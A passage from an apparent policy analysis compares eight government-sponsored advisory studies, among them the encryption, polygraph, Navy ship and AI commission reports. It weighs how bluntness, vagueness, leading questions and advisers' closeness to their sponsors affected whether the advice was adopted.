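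|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Defense and Commerce | Its encryption policy was failing | Very little |
| Fuel economy | Transportation | Not much | Under five months to write a draft |
| Polygraph | Energy | Screening wasn't accurate enough to rely on | No written records of confessions |
| Navy fleet | The Pentagon | MITRE: stop building the Littoral Combat Ship | Operational concepts suggested by the Navy |
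| AI in the Pentagon | The Pentagon's AI office | Its mission was vague | Ethics excluded |
| AI commission | The Pentagon, by law | The Pentagon was unprepared | Told to advance AI |
| GPS interference | Defense | Most ordinary receivers would be fine | No verdict on the FCC's decision |
| AI and jobs | National Science Foundation | Nothing | An update of a 2017 study |

The encryption committee, the polygraph committee and MITRE contradicted their sponsors most directly. The sponsors of the first two initially rejected the advice, but within four years policy had moved most of the way toward what both committees recommended. The Navy kept buying the ship that MITRE had advised it to drop. Among the reports that mostly suited their sponsors, the fuel economy study and the AI commission's report influenced policy, while the study of AI and jobs has produced no law. So there is no sign that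 bluntness reduced adoption. Eight cases are too few to show a strong pattern, though, and people may remember the encryption and polygraph reports partly because the government eventually gave way.

Vagueness seems to be a bigger handicap. The polygraph committee's conclusion was short and clear enough for a senator to use against the Energy Department. The 28 "opportunities" in the study of AI and jobs were too vague to be used that way.

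The GPS committee had the narrowest task and changed nothing, while the AI commission had the most leading question and got the most into law. Congress had asked the commission how to do something that many members already wanted to do, which helps to explain why they liked the answers. Judged by the number of recommendations adopted, a leading question helps. But it also keeps some options from reaching Congress, and a count of adoptions can't show what was left out.

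### The case for staying close

People who run FFRDCs would object to treating closeness as a defect, because analysts who know an agency understand its data, its vocabulary and what it could realistically do, which makes their advice easier to use. The contracting rules also treat familiarity as a strength. Before renewing a center's agreement, which can last no more than five years, the sponsor must assess both the center's objectivity and its familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The same official may have to judge whether the analysts know the agency well enough and whether they are too attached to it to be objective.

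The cases support part of this argument. MITRE could rerun the Navy's own method because it knew how the method worked, and the Navy's in-house team was bold once it no longer had to go through the usual internal review. Closeness helped most when the people nearby could act on the advice. The AI commission, for example, was close to the congressional committees responsible for the defense bill, which could act on its recommendations.

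A committee can get access to an agency's information without being close to the agency, though. Congress gave the encryption committee access to the NSA's secrets by writing a duty to cooperate into the mandate, and the committee still told the administration it was wrong.
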